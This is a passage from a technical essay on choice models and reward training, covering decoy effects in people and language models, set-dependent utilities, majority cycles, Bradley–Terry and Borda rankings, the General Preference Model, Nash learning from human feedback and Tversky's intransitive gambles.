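For a fixed list of options, a random utility model is a distribution over orderings, so a mixture of Plackett–Luce models can approximate it by giving each ordering its own component, with scores that fall by 5 from each option to the next. With three options, such a component picks its top option 99.3% of the time, and larger steps bring this as close to 100% as we like. Ten options have 3.6 million orderings, but at most 4,098 are needed to match the choice probabilities, because those probabilities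 have only 4,097 free values.

McFadden and Train's version also covers options the analyst has not seen, so it needs more conditions. Attributes must lie in a closed and bounded range, utility must vary continuously with them, and ties must have probability zero. The analyst must also be free to use any distribution for *β* and to include powers and products of the attributes in *x*. The theorem doesn't give the number of components a real dataset needs or guarantee that an analyst could estimate them. No mixed logit model can produce the decoy effect, because every mixed logit model is a random utility model.

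### Decoys and compromises in people

*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reported the first evidence that people violate regularity in this way. Participants chose between two products, each better on one of two attributes, with and without a decoy that only one of the products dominated. According to The Decision Lab's *Asymmetrically Dominated Choice*, in every product category except lottery tickets, adding the decoy shifted choices towards the product that dominated it.

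In a later experiment by Simonson and Tversky (1992), 36% of people chose an elegant pen instead of six dollars. When the experimenters added a plainer pen, 2% chose it and the elegant pen's share rose to 46%. Each group had a little over a hundred people, so this rise is only about 1.5 standard errors. The case against regularity rests on many such comparisons rather than any single one.

In 1989, Itamar Simonson introduced the compromise effect, in which brands tend to gain share when they become the middle option. He found that both this effect and the attraction effect tend to be stronger when people expect to justify their choice to others. He suggested that people who are unsure what they prefer pick the option supported by the best reasons, and "it dominates a rival" and "it avoids extremes" are easy reasons to give. The strong form in the table above comes from Simonson and Tversky's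 experiment with three cameras. The middle camera's odds against the cheap one rose from 1 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1, which is clear evidence against Luce's axiom. Its share rose from 50% to 57%, but that is only about one standard error, so the experiment is weak evidence against regularity.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, repeated both tests with 501 people and new descriptions of printers, televisions and telephone plans. The attraction effect appeared again. They estimated that a person evenly split between two options would choose the target about 60% of the time once the decoy was added. They found no compromise effect overall, but in an unplanned analysis they did find one among people who took longer to answer.

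Researchers disagree about how often decoys matter outside such experiments. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, cite Frederick and colleagues (2014) and Yang and Lynn (2014), who reported failures to reproduce the decoy effect. Frederick's team found that the effect usually appears when each attribute is given as a number, such as a toaster oven's durability of 7.2. It usually disappears when people taste a drink or judge a hotel room partly from a photograph. Huber and colleagues (2014) replied that the effect is reproducible when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. They also defended it as a test of choice theory, regardless of its value to shops.

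Both sides can be right, because a few reliable violations refute regularity as a general law even if most real menus contain no effective decoy. Annotators who compare a chatbot's answers read prose rather than numerical ratings, and may not notice that one answer is worse than another in every respect. The numerical experiments therefore probably overstate the size of the effect in chatbot comparisons.

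### Decoys shown to language models

Valkanova and Yordanov asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. In one task, a nurse needed experience in clinical decision-making and patient care, which the prompt listed as equally important. The target candidate had three years of the first and six of the second, the competitor had six and three, and the decoy had two and five. The decoy was therefore worse than the target on both counts but worse than the competitor on only one. Because the models were strongly sensitive to the order of the candidates, the researchers averaged the results over all orders.

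Adding the decoy raised the target's share in all six jobs for GPT-3.5 and in five of six for GPT-4. The exception was mechanical engineer, though a decoy with the same degree as the target did raise the target's share there. Candidates who were worse than both of the others had little influence. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect, for instance when the third candidate had one year of the first kind of experience and eight of the second. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the attraction effect. An applicant could therefore benefit from submitting a second, slightly worse CV under another name.

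Results for shopping choices are less consistent. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) asked language models to choose among frying pans, phones, cars and houses with stated prices and quality ratings. The table gives the percentage-point change in the target's share after they added a decoy.

| Model | Target is the more expensive option | Target is the cheaper option |
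|---|---|---|
| DaVinci | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-003, tuned on instructions and feedback | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5, tuned on instructions | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral-Instruct, tuned on instructions | +24 | −3 |
| GPT-4 | +38 | +5 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning on instructions and human feedback amplifies human-like biases. The evidence on decoys is mixed, since several tuned models score near zero or below. Some scores also reflect behavior unrelated to decoys. DaVinci almost always picked the last option, whatever it was. Flan-T5 already chose the expensive target nearly 100% of the time without a decoy, so adding one could hardly raise that share.

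The same ceiling may have affected Peng and colleagues' digital twins, which were copies of GPT-4.1 that each received one participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins showed no attraction effect, and adding an extreme option significantly lowered the share of the option that became the compromise. But the twins chose the target far more often than their human counterparts, which left little room for a decoy to raise its share.

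Two other studies suggest that language models acting as agents show a decoy effect. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) simulated drivers with a language model and added an inferior road. They rarely chose it, but more of them took the road that dominated it. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites work by Bösch (2025) in which decoys systematically shifted the product choices of agents that operate a graphical interface. Together with the hiring results, these studies show that language models can violate regularity. The size and even the direction of the effect vary too much between models and tasks to predict the effect for a new model or task.

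### Letting utility depend on the set

The *universal logit* model, which Daniel McFadden and colleagues introduced in 1977, keeps Luce's formula but gives an option a different utility in each menu:

$$P_S(j) = \frac{e^{u_j(S)}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{u_k(S)}}.$$

Setting *u*_j(*S*) to log *P*_S(*j*) reproduces any positive choice probabilities, including those that show decoy effects. Because this model can fit any such probabilities, it makes no predictions about untested menus unless the analyst restricts how utility may depend on the set.

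Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, do this by splitting the utility into parts:

$$u_j(S) = v_j(\varnothing) + \sum_{k} v_j(\{k\}) + \sum_{k<l} v_j(\{k,l\}) + \cdots$$

The first part depends only on option *j*. The next sum adds the effect of each other option in the menu, the one after that the effect of each pair of other options, and so on. An attraction effect is a positive *v*_A({C}), and a similarity effect is a negative term of the same kind. A compromise effect is a positive *v*_j({*k*, *l*}), since an option is in the middle only when both extremes are present.

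In the television example, the log odds of A over B rise from −0.41 to 0.25 when C is added, a shift of 0.65. Any shift violates Luce's axiom. Violating regularity requires a shift large enough to raise A's share even though 2% of customers choose C, which here is only about 0.03.

The number of free values grows quickly with the size of the groups whose effects we allow:

| Effects allowed | 10 options | 100 options |
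|---|---|---|
| None (Luce's axiom) | 9 | 99 |
| Single other options | 89 | 9,899 |
| Single options and pairs | 404 | 490,049 |
| Groups of every size | 4,097 | about 6 × 10³¹ |

DeepHalo uses a neural network that takes the options' features as input, so it doesn't have to estimate each value separately. Each layer averages information over the whole menu and uses the result to adjust every option's representation. In the basic version, each additional layer allows effects from groups one option larger, so the analyst can cap group size by limiting the number of layers.

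Large groups still require a lot of data. To test how well the network could represent them, Zhang and colleagues generated 80 choices from every possible menu of 15 products out of 20. They fitted the resulting choices, more than 1.2 million in total, with networks of 200,000 or 500,000 parameters. Modelling real choices seems to require less, since a network limited to single options and pairs fitted a dataset of how people in the San Francisco Bay Area travel to the shops almost as well as one without that limit.

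DeepHalo predicted held-out choices better than the standard logit model on all five real datasets, but set-dependence explains only part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues also tested RUMnet, a neural network restricted to random utility models. It achieved about 82% of DeepHalo's log-likelihood improvement over standard logit on London travel choices and about 48% on Expedia hotel bookings. The rest may come from context effects, but the two networks also differ in other ways. A good overall fit is therefore weaker evidence against regularity than a direct comparison of two menus.

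Simpler models are easier to interpret but cover fewer effects. In *Learning Choice Functions*, Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019) propose taking each option's own score and adding the average effect of its neighbours, with each neighbour considered separately. In their example, *a* scores higher than *b* when the third option is *c*, but lower when it is *d*. This model handles decoys but has no term for being between two extremes. They also propose a network that summarises the whole menu first. It can represent larger groups but, as Zhang and colleagues note, it mixes the effects of different group sizes.

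*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* examines a rule that scores options by their rank on each attribute. The rule produces an attraction effect because a decoy improves the target's standing on one attribute without helping its rival. It can't make a compromise the most popular choice, because the middle option ranks second on both attributes, while each extreme ranks first on one and third on the other. Whatever the weights on the attributes, the extremes' average score equals the middle option's, so at least one extreme scores as high or higher.

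Set-dependent models are also hard to use for reward training, which requires a single score for each response. In these models, a response has a utility only relative to a menu, and choice data can't isolate the part of that utility due to the response alone. The developer has to pick a reference menu, and the same responses may rank differently under different menus.

### What isolated pairs can and cannot reveal

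When people see only A and B, the data determine a single quantity, the log odds between them. In the decomposition, that quantity is

$$v_A(\varnothing) + v_A(\{B\}) - v_B(\varnothing) - v_B(\{A\}).$$

For the televisions it equals −0.41. No number of further comparisons of A with B will show whether B makes A look better or worse, or how C would affect either. Comparing A with C and B with C doesn't help, because the decoy effect is a change in the choice between A and B when C is present. Two populations can therefore agree on every pair even if only one is susceptible to decoys.

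An analyst can still use pairwise choices to predict an option's share of a larger menu if there is no decoy effect. Suppose 40% of people prefer A to B and 98% prefer A to C when they see only two options at a time. Between 38% and 40% must then prefer A to both, so every random utility model puts A's share of the three-option menu in that range. A share of 55% would refute all of these models, whatever their noise, correlations or hidden groups.

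Developers who collect both rankings and isolated pairs may already have the data for such a test. Under random utility, people should place A above B equally often in both. If C acts as a decoy, 40% might prefer A when comparing only A and B, while at least 55% rank A above B when C is on the list. Splitting the rankings into pairs and pooling them with the isolated ones would hide this difference. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) reports a related problem in surveys that ask people which items are most similar. Violations of Luce's axiom were as prominent in randomly generated questions as in questions designed to provoke context effects. Splitting choices from large sets into smaller comparisons, a common practice with such data, ignores these violations.

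Pairwise choices can also show how the surrounding text affects a decision. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 language models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard and a premium product. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt framed the purchase as a pleasure rather than a practical need. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced this sensitivity. Similar cues attached to earlier questions in the prompt also shifted answers to a later, neutral one. Earlier pairs in a session may therefore affect later choices, and an analyst can check for this only if the dataset records the order in which the pairs appeared.

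## Majority cycles among people who are each consistent

Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each annotator has a consistent order, yet two-thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in a 1785 essay on voting.

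No single scale can express this cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If annotators compare every pair equally often, each answer wins half its comparisons. Fitted Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each answer's number of wins, so all three scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. The prediction for A against C is worse if nobody compares them, because the model then matches the other two rates exactly and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true rate is 33%.

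A general random utility model fits the cycle exactly by giving each of the three orderings a probability of 1/3. A mixture with one Bradley–Terry component for each ordering can come as close as we like. With the earlier score gaps of 5, the pooled rates are 66.2%. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) lists cycles and variation between annotators as two shortcomings of a single reward. In Condorcet's example, the variation between annotators causes the cycle.

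### How strong a cycle can be

Consider the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". No ordering satisfies all of them, and every ordering satisfies at least one. Averaging over any population of consistent people gives

$$1 \le P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) \le 2.$$

Condorcet's three groups reach the upper limit. A cycle in which each answer wins 70% of the time would give a sum of 2.1, so neither a random utility model nor a mixture of any number of reward models can produce it. About 400 comparisons of each pair would usually be enough to show that such a cycle exceeds the limit.

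Mathematicians call these conditions *triangle inequalities*, because we can rewrite the lower limit as *P*(A, C) ≤ *P*(A, B) + *P*(B, C). The conditions can also fail when the majorities don't form a cycle. In the earlier pattern, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time, so the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which exceeds the upper limit of 2.

The proof assumes that the same mix of people answers all three questions. If experts compare A with B while beginners compare B with C, the sum can exceed 2 even though everyone is consistent.

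Longer cycles can have larger majorities. If ten equal groups of people rank ten options in the same circular order, with each group starting one place further along than the last, then 90% of people prefer each option to the next one in the circle.

### Cycles from independent noise

A cycle doesn't require groups with different tastes. The three independent utilities in the first section, whose noise had different shapes, formed a cycle with rates of 60%, 60% and 64%. Changing the probability of 0.6 in that example to 0.618 makes all three rates 61.8%. Trybuła (1961), in *On the Paradox of Three Random Variables*, proved that the three rates can't all exceed 61.8% when the utilities are independent. Condorcet's rate of 66.7% therefore requires correlated utilities, which arise when people belong to groups.

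The table compares the strongest three-way cycle each model can produce, if all three rates are equal.

| Model | Highest rate |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, Case V, correlated probit, elimination by aspects | 50% (no cycle) |
| Independent utilities with noise of different shapes | 61.8% |
| Any random utility model or mixture | 66.7% |

Correlated probit and elimination by aspects are in the top row because both satisfy moderate transitivity.

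### More than five options

The *linear ordering polytope* is the set of all pairwise tables that consistent people could produce. Each corner is a single ordering, with every probability equal to 0 or 1, and every other point is an average of corners. Dridi proved in 1980 that with up to five options, a table belongs to this set if every group of three options satisfies the triangle inequalities.

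Six options need conditions beyond the triangle inequalities. Suppose a chatbot gives answers A, B and C, and an editor revises them into A′, B′ and C′. Everyone prefers A′ to B and C, B′ to A and C, and C′ to A and B. People split 50–50 on every other pair, including each answer and its own revision. Every group of three options then satisfies the triangle inequalities.

But no population of consistent people could produce this table. Anyone who prefers A to A′ must have the order B′, A, A′, B, and so must prefer B′ to B. By the same argument, that person prefers C′ to C. Each person can therefore prefer at most one original to its own revision, so the three shares can add up to at most 100%, but in this table they add up to 150%.

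The number of conditions grows very quickly with the number of options. Six options require 910 conditions, of which only 70 are triangle inequalities or limits on single probabilities, and seven require 87,472. In practice, researchers can instead check whether some distribution over orderings fits the table, but the number of orderings also grows quickly.

### Which answer a Bradley–Terry fit puts first

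A reward model trained on preferences that are cyclic, or that don't fit Bradley–Terry for some other reason, still produces a ranking. Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda score, as in the example of near-copies. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any score to each response.

Let *z* be a rival drawn from the same distribution as the responses in the comparisons, and let *F* be the logistic link. Training minimises

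$$-\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\big[P(y,z)\log F(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

The slope of log *F*(*t*) is 1 − *F*(*t*). Setting the derivative with respect to *r*(*y*) to zero therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y,z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

The left side is the Borda score of *y*, if we count a response as beating itself half the time. The right side is an increasing function of *r*(*y*), the same one for every response, so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward. The proof assumes that the best scores are finite, which is Ford's condition from earlier, but it doesn't assume that Bradley–Terry describes the annotators correctly.

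Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry, and later Ford, rediscovered it. All four assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true.

Ranking by Borda score can overrule a majority even when there is no cycle. Suppose three annotators rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so A is what voting theorists call a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other one head to head. But B beats C unanimously, and this gives B the highest reward:

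| Answer | Comparisons won out of 10 | Borda score against the other two | Bradley–Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 7 | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 2 | 20% | 0 |

The fitted model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time, but the true rate is 60%. Training on these rewards with *β* at 5 would multiply the odds of B relative to A by about 4.6.

There is a reasonable case for B, since nobody ranks it last and two of the five annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over ones with a narrow majority behind them, and mention the usual criticism that this can reward bland answers. For reward training, I find it more troubling that the choice between A and B depends on how often the language model happened to write C. B wins only because it beats C, which all five annotators rank below B. If C makes up less than a fifth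 of the sampled responses, A gets the higher reward.

Developers who reduce each pair to its majority label get a different ranking. Halpern and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry training then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, this puts A first. In Condorcet's example, using majority labels turns three rates of 67% into three rates of 100%, which sum to 3. Majority labels can thus create a cycle that no mixture can reproduce, so a developer who intends to fit a mixture should keep the original votes.

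### Models that do without utilities

If a cycle is too strong for any random utility model, an analyst can model the pairs directly, for example by training a neural network that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. This can represent any cycle, but comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 predictions, and swapping the order of two responses may change the prediction.

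Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with the General Preference Model. Their network reads each response separately and gives it a vector *v* instead of a score. The log odds that response *i* beats response *j* are

$$s(i,j) = v_i^{\top} R\, v_j, \qquad R^{\top} = -R.$$

The condition on *R* makes the matrix *skew-symmetric*, so *s*(*i*, *j*) = −*s*(*j*, *i*) and the order of the responses doesn't matter. One hundred responses need only 100 passes through the network, followed by arithmetic that takes little compute.

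With two-dimensional vectors of equal length, each response is a point on a circle and the formula becomes

$$s(i,j) = \lambda \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j),$$

where *θ* is the response's angle and *λ* sets the strength of the preferences. For Condorcet's cycle, we place the three answers 120 degrees apart. The sine is then 0.866 for every link of the cycle, and a *λ* of 0.80 gives odds of 2 to 1. A larger *λ* gives a cycle of 70% or even 99%. If all the responses instead lie close together on the circle, the sine is nearly proportional to the difference in angle, and the model behaves like Bradley–Terry.

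Zhang and colleagues proved that vectors with enough dimensions can reproduce any table of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. A model this flexible, like the universal logit model, makes no predictions until the analyst restricts it. Here, the analyst limits the number of dimensions and has a network compute the vectors from the text.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identify a weakness. Suppose three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them. In two dimensions, the three answers must be spread around the whole circle, but an answer can only beat those that lie within the half-circle on one side of it. Additional dimensions solve this case, but for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle that leaves no room for an answer that beats everything. Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary reward:

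$$s(i,j) = \big(r_i - r_j\big) + v_i^{\top} R\, v_j.$$

If the fourth answer's reward is high enough, it beats the other three whatever their cycle looks like.

The hybrid model is based on a theorem from game theory. Any table of log odds splits in exactly one way into differences between scores and a remainder that averages to zero for every response. Huang's team calls the remainder cyclic, but it can be large even when there is no majority cycle. In the earlier example of the corrected typo, X⁺ beats X 95% of the time, X and Y tie, and X⁺ beats Y 52% of the time. The remainder adds 0.95 to the log odds of X⁺ over X, of X over Y, and of Y over X⁺. The remainder therefore contains a cycle although the majority preferences do not, and this cycle arises because X and X⁺ are near-copies. A model with a "cyclic" part may therefore improve predictions by capturing similarity between responses.

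### Whether the benchmark gains come from cycles

Both teams trained their models on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a model prefers the better of two responses. Huang's team also used RewardBench 2, where the model has to pick the best of four. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for each model with its best number of dimensions.

| Test | Base network | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
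|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, original results | Gemma 2B | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
| RewardBench, 2026 rerun | Gemma 2B | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench, original results | Llama 8B | 90.6 | 91.9 | – |
| RewardBench, 2026 rerun | Llama 8B | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma 2B | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | Llama 8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The original gain of 7.4 points with Gemma shrank to 1.2 in the rerun, mainly because the Bradley–Terry baseline improved by 4.9 points. The two teams trained the same baseline differently, and that changed its score by more than most of the gains in the table.

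The remaining gains are also close to what chance could produce. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid model's advantage on questions with several correct answers, where it scored 74.5% with Llama and the other two models each scored 73.5%. That is a difference of one question, 76 correct out of 102 against 75. For one Gemma model, the standard error of the average over all six parts of RewardBench 2 is about 1.3 points, which is as large as the hybrid model's lead over the General Preference Model.

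Cycles can't explain gains on these benchmarks. A cycle needs at least three responses that beat each other in turn, while both benchmarks test whether the model prefers good responses to bad ones. A single reward that was high for every good response and low for every bad one would score perfectly. Any real gain presumably comes from the extra flexibility of the vectors, or from the part of the network that adjusts them to each prompt. Huang's team also found that the vectors in one of their trained models did not average to zero, although a purely cyclic part requires them to. They acknowledge that this part may capture some of the ordinary ranking.

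Zhang's team tested cycles directly, but had to construct them. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions, and looked for sets of three responses where A beat B on one criterion, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of these preferences correctly, while Bradley–Terry scored between 50% and 63% on the four sets of cycles. A single reward can get at most two of the three links right, or 67%, so Bradley–Terry came close to its ceiling on three of the four sets. The experiment confirms that the vectors can learn cycles, but it doesn't measure how often annotators produce them, since these cycles exist only because the criterion changed from pair to pair.

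Results from training language models are mixed too. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare its answers with a reference model's. At the end of training, the General Preference Model gave a higher win rate than Bradley–Terry in all four settings, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. But it also led to longer answers, which automated judges tend to favour. After a correction for length, its win rate was lower than Bradley–Terry's in all four settings, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

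With the smaller preference model and the same training algorithm, Huang's team measured length-corrected win rates of 43.0% for the hybrid model and 40.1% for Bradley–Terry. With the larger preference model, both rates were 40.6%. The team's headline result of 44.8% also uses a new training schedule, which puts more weight on the ordinary reward in early rounds.

### Choosing an answer when majorities form a cycle

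Even with a model that can represent a cycle, the developer still has to decide which answer the chatbot should give. Under ordinary reward training, the three answers in Condorcet's cycle get equal rewards, so training doesn't change their relative probabilities. If the chatbot always answered A before training, it will still do so afterwards, although two-thirds of people prefer C to A.

Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn proposed choosing at random using a *maximal lottery*, a probability distribution over the options that no option beats more than half the time. One always exists, by the same theorem that guarantees an optimal strategy in games such as rock-paper-scissors. For Condorcet's cycle, the lottery gives each answer a probability of 1/3.

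When the majorities in a three-way cycle differ in size, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The example of near-copies from Procaccia's team was a majority cycle. A beat B and B beat C, each by 14 points above one half, and C beat A by 5 points. A and C therefore each get 14/33, or 42%, and B gets 5/33, or 15%. Adding an exact copy of C splits C's 42% between the two copies and leaves A and B unchanged, whereas Bradley–Terry training moved B from second place to first.

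*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to language models. It looks for a policy *π* that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

*P*(*π* ≻ *π*′) is the probability that people prefer a response from *π* to one from *π*′. Game theorists call the solution a Nash equilibrium. The solution is a maximal lottery if the policy can give any response any probability and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting point. The developer needs a model that predicts pairwise preferences, such as the General Preference Model, but doesn't need a reward.

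One common algorithm samples several responses from the current policy, estimates how often each would beat the others, and updates the policy to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big),$$

where *η* is the step size. Suppose the policy answers A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and people's preferences form Condorcet's cycle. C now wins 53% of its comparisons, A wins 52%, and B wins 45%, so C's share grows fastest. As C becomes common, B does better, because B beats C. The policy therefore keeps circling instead of settling down.

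Zhang's and Huang's teams each proved that versions of this algorithm approach an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. But both proofs are about the average of the policies from all rounds. In their experiments, the teams trained for three rounds and evaluated each round's policy separately, so the guarantee has little bearing on those results. Munos and colleagues proposed an algorithm that penalizes moving away from a reference policy, which makes its latest policy converge without averaging.

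Halpern and colleagues list optimal welfare guarantees among the advantages of Nash learning, but it doesn't represent minorities. In the example with five annotators, the maximal lottery always picks A, although two of the five rank A last. A 51% majority would be enough for the same result. A developer who wants the chatbot to reflect disagreement needs a different objective, whether or not there is a cycle.

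### How often real majorities form cycles

*On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox* (Van Deemen, 2014) collected published studies of 265 elections and found cycles in 25 of them, or 9.4%. That rate is probably an overestimate, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that contains a cycle.

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, looked for cycles among AI models. They examined seven sets of comparisons, five of them from Chatbot Arena, and found cycles in four:

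| Task | Each model beats the next, and the last beats the first |
|---|---|
| Questions about images | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Generating images | Three anonymised models, B, D and C |
| Chat, 2023 | RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B, GPT4All-13B-Snoozy |
| Generating video | AnimateDiff, VideoCrafter2, T2V-Turbo |

They conclude that such violations of transitivity are "quite common in real-world preference data", but the rates they report make this hard to support. Among the image generators, B beat D 52% of the time, D beat C 52% of the time, and C beat B 51% of the time. An analyst needs about 4,900 votes on a pair to distinguish 52% from an even split, and about 19,600 for 51%.

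Chance also produces cycles easily among models of similar quality. Three equally good models will form a cycle a quarter of the time if different people vote on each pair, as with the three independent comparisons discussed under rankings. (If the same large group of people ranked all three at random, the chance would be only about 9%, because each person's three preferences must be consistent.) In the image data, four models were all within two points of an even split with each other. If those four were equally good, at least one cycle would appear among them 62.5% of the time.

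The 2023 chat data have the same problem. The public dataset contains about 33,000 conversations with 20 models, or roughly 170 per pair on average. With 170 votes, a model must win about 58% for its lead to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Gharat and colleagues included any set of models in which each pair had at least one comparison, so some pairs may have had far fewer votes.

Even if the image-generation cycle is real, it is weak. The three rates add up to 1.55, well below the limit of 2, so people with different but consistent tastes could produce it. Each of the seven datasets also had one model that beat all the others, so none of the cycles affected the choice of the best model.

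Arena votes are also indirect evidence about reward training. They compare models across many prompts, whereas a reward model scores responses to the same prompt. One model may be better at poetry and another at code, which can create a cycle between models even if people agree about every response. To test for the cycles that matter in reward training, developers would need many people to judge the same three responses. Establishing a 55% majority for one pair takes about 800 votes, far more than annotation projects normally collect.

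## Cyclic choices by one person: Tversky's gambles and their reanalysis

One person's repeated choices can also form cycles. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for such cycles by asking students to choose between pairs of gambles. Each of his five gambles pays its prize with the stated chance and otherwise pays nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
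|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw each prize as a number, but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The discs for neighbouring gambles looked nearly the same, so Tversky expected some students to ignore the difference and take the larger prize. They would choose a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over e. But the discs for a and e clearly differed, so the same students would choose e over a for its better chance of winning, which completes a cycle.

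Tversky called this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. If the chances of winning differ by more than some threshold, the person takes the gamble with the better chance, and otherwise the one with the larger prize. He thought people used similar rules outside the laboratory. For example, a car buyer might accept one accessory after another, because each adds little to the price, and then find that he would rather have the basic car than pay $504 for all of them.

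### Eight students, twenty choices per pair

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates attended a screening session. Eight of them mostly chose the gamble with the larger prize in neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a, and Tversky invited only these eight to the main experiment. They came once a week for five weeks and judged all ten pairs four times per session, so each student made 20 choices per pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make their earlier answers harder to remember. The table shows how often three of the students chose the first gamble in each pair.

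| Pair | Subject 1 | Subject 3 | Subject 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| b over c | 85% | 80% | 65% |
| c over d | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| d over e | 85% | 100% | 40% |
| a over e | 15% | 25% | 85% |

Subjects 1 and 3 followed the predicted pattern, while Subject 8 mostly took the larger prize even when the chances of winning clearly differed. Tversky reported that six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and that the violations were significant for five of them. Interviewed afterwards, Subject 4 described almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. Yet the students were nearly certain that their preferences were transitive.

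The cycles depended on the design of the gambles. Of 36 other students, 13 showed the screening pattern with the original gambles. Only 6 did so when Tversky doubled the steps in probability, and 8 when he used smaller prizes that differed by ten cents.

In Tversky's second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. He again screened the participants, selecting 15 of 36. Their choices formed cycles in 31% of all triples, compared with 20% under the best-fitting model that satisfied weak transitivity. But each student judged each pair only three times, so the results provide little evidence about any one person.

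Selecting participants this way is reasonable for testing whether anyone makes cyclic choices, because the main experiment used new data. But it means the results can't show how common such people are.

### What a real cycle would rule out

Tversky proposed a more general model in which people compare options one attribute at a time. In this *additive difference model*, a person prefers *x* to *y* when

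$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x)-u_i(y)\big) > 0.$$

Here *u*_i(*x*) is the value of option *x* on attribute *i*, and the increasing function *φ*_i determines how much a difference on that attribute counts. If every *φ*_i is a straight line, the formula compares two total scores, so preferences are transitive. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this is the only way to guarantee transitivity. With two attributes, the functions can be curved, but they must have the same shape once we rescale one of them.

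Curvature can produce a cycle even when a person uses all the information. Suppose that for two gambles *k* steps apart in the table, the larger prize is worth *k* points and the better chance is worth 0.4*k*² points. The gamble with the larger prize then leads by 0.6 points at one step and 0.4 points at two steps, but trails by 0.6 points at three steps, so this person prefers a to c, c to d, and d to a.

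A real cycle in one person's majority choices would rule out the single-scale models, correlated probit and elimination by aspects. It would rule out random utility models, including mixtures, only if it also violated the triangle inequality. Subject 3 chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e 100% of the time, and e over a 75% of the time. As proportions, these rates sum to 2.35, above the triangle inequality's limit of 2. If they are accurate, we need a model such as the General Preference Model or Tversky's own.

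### One person with several rankings

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong test of whether a person has transitive preferences. Their example is a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place closest to where she has just taught. Her rankings on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays are the three orders in Condorcet's example. If the student offers her each pair of places equally often on each day, her overall choices form a cycle, even though her ranking is consistent on each day.

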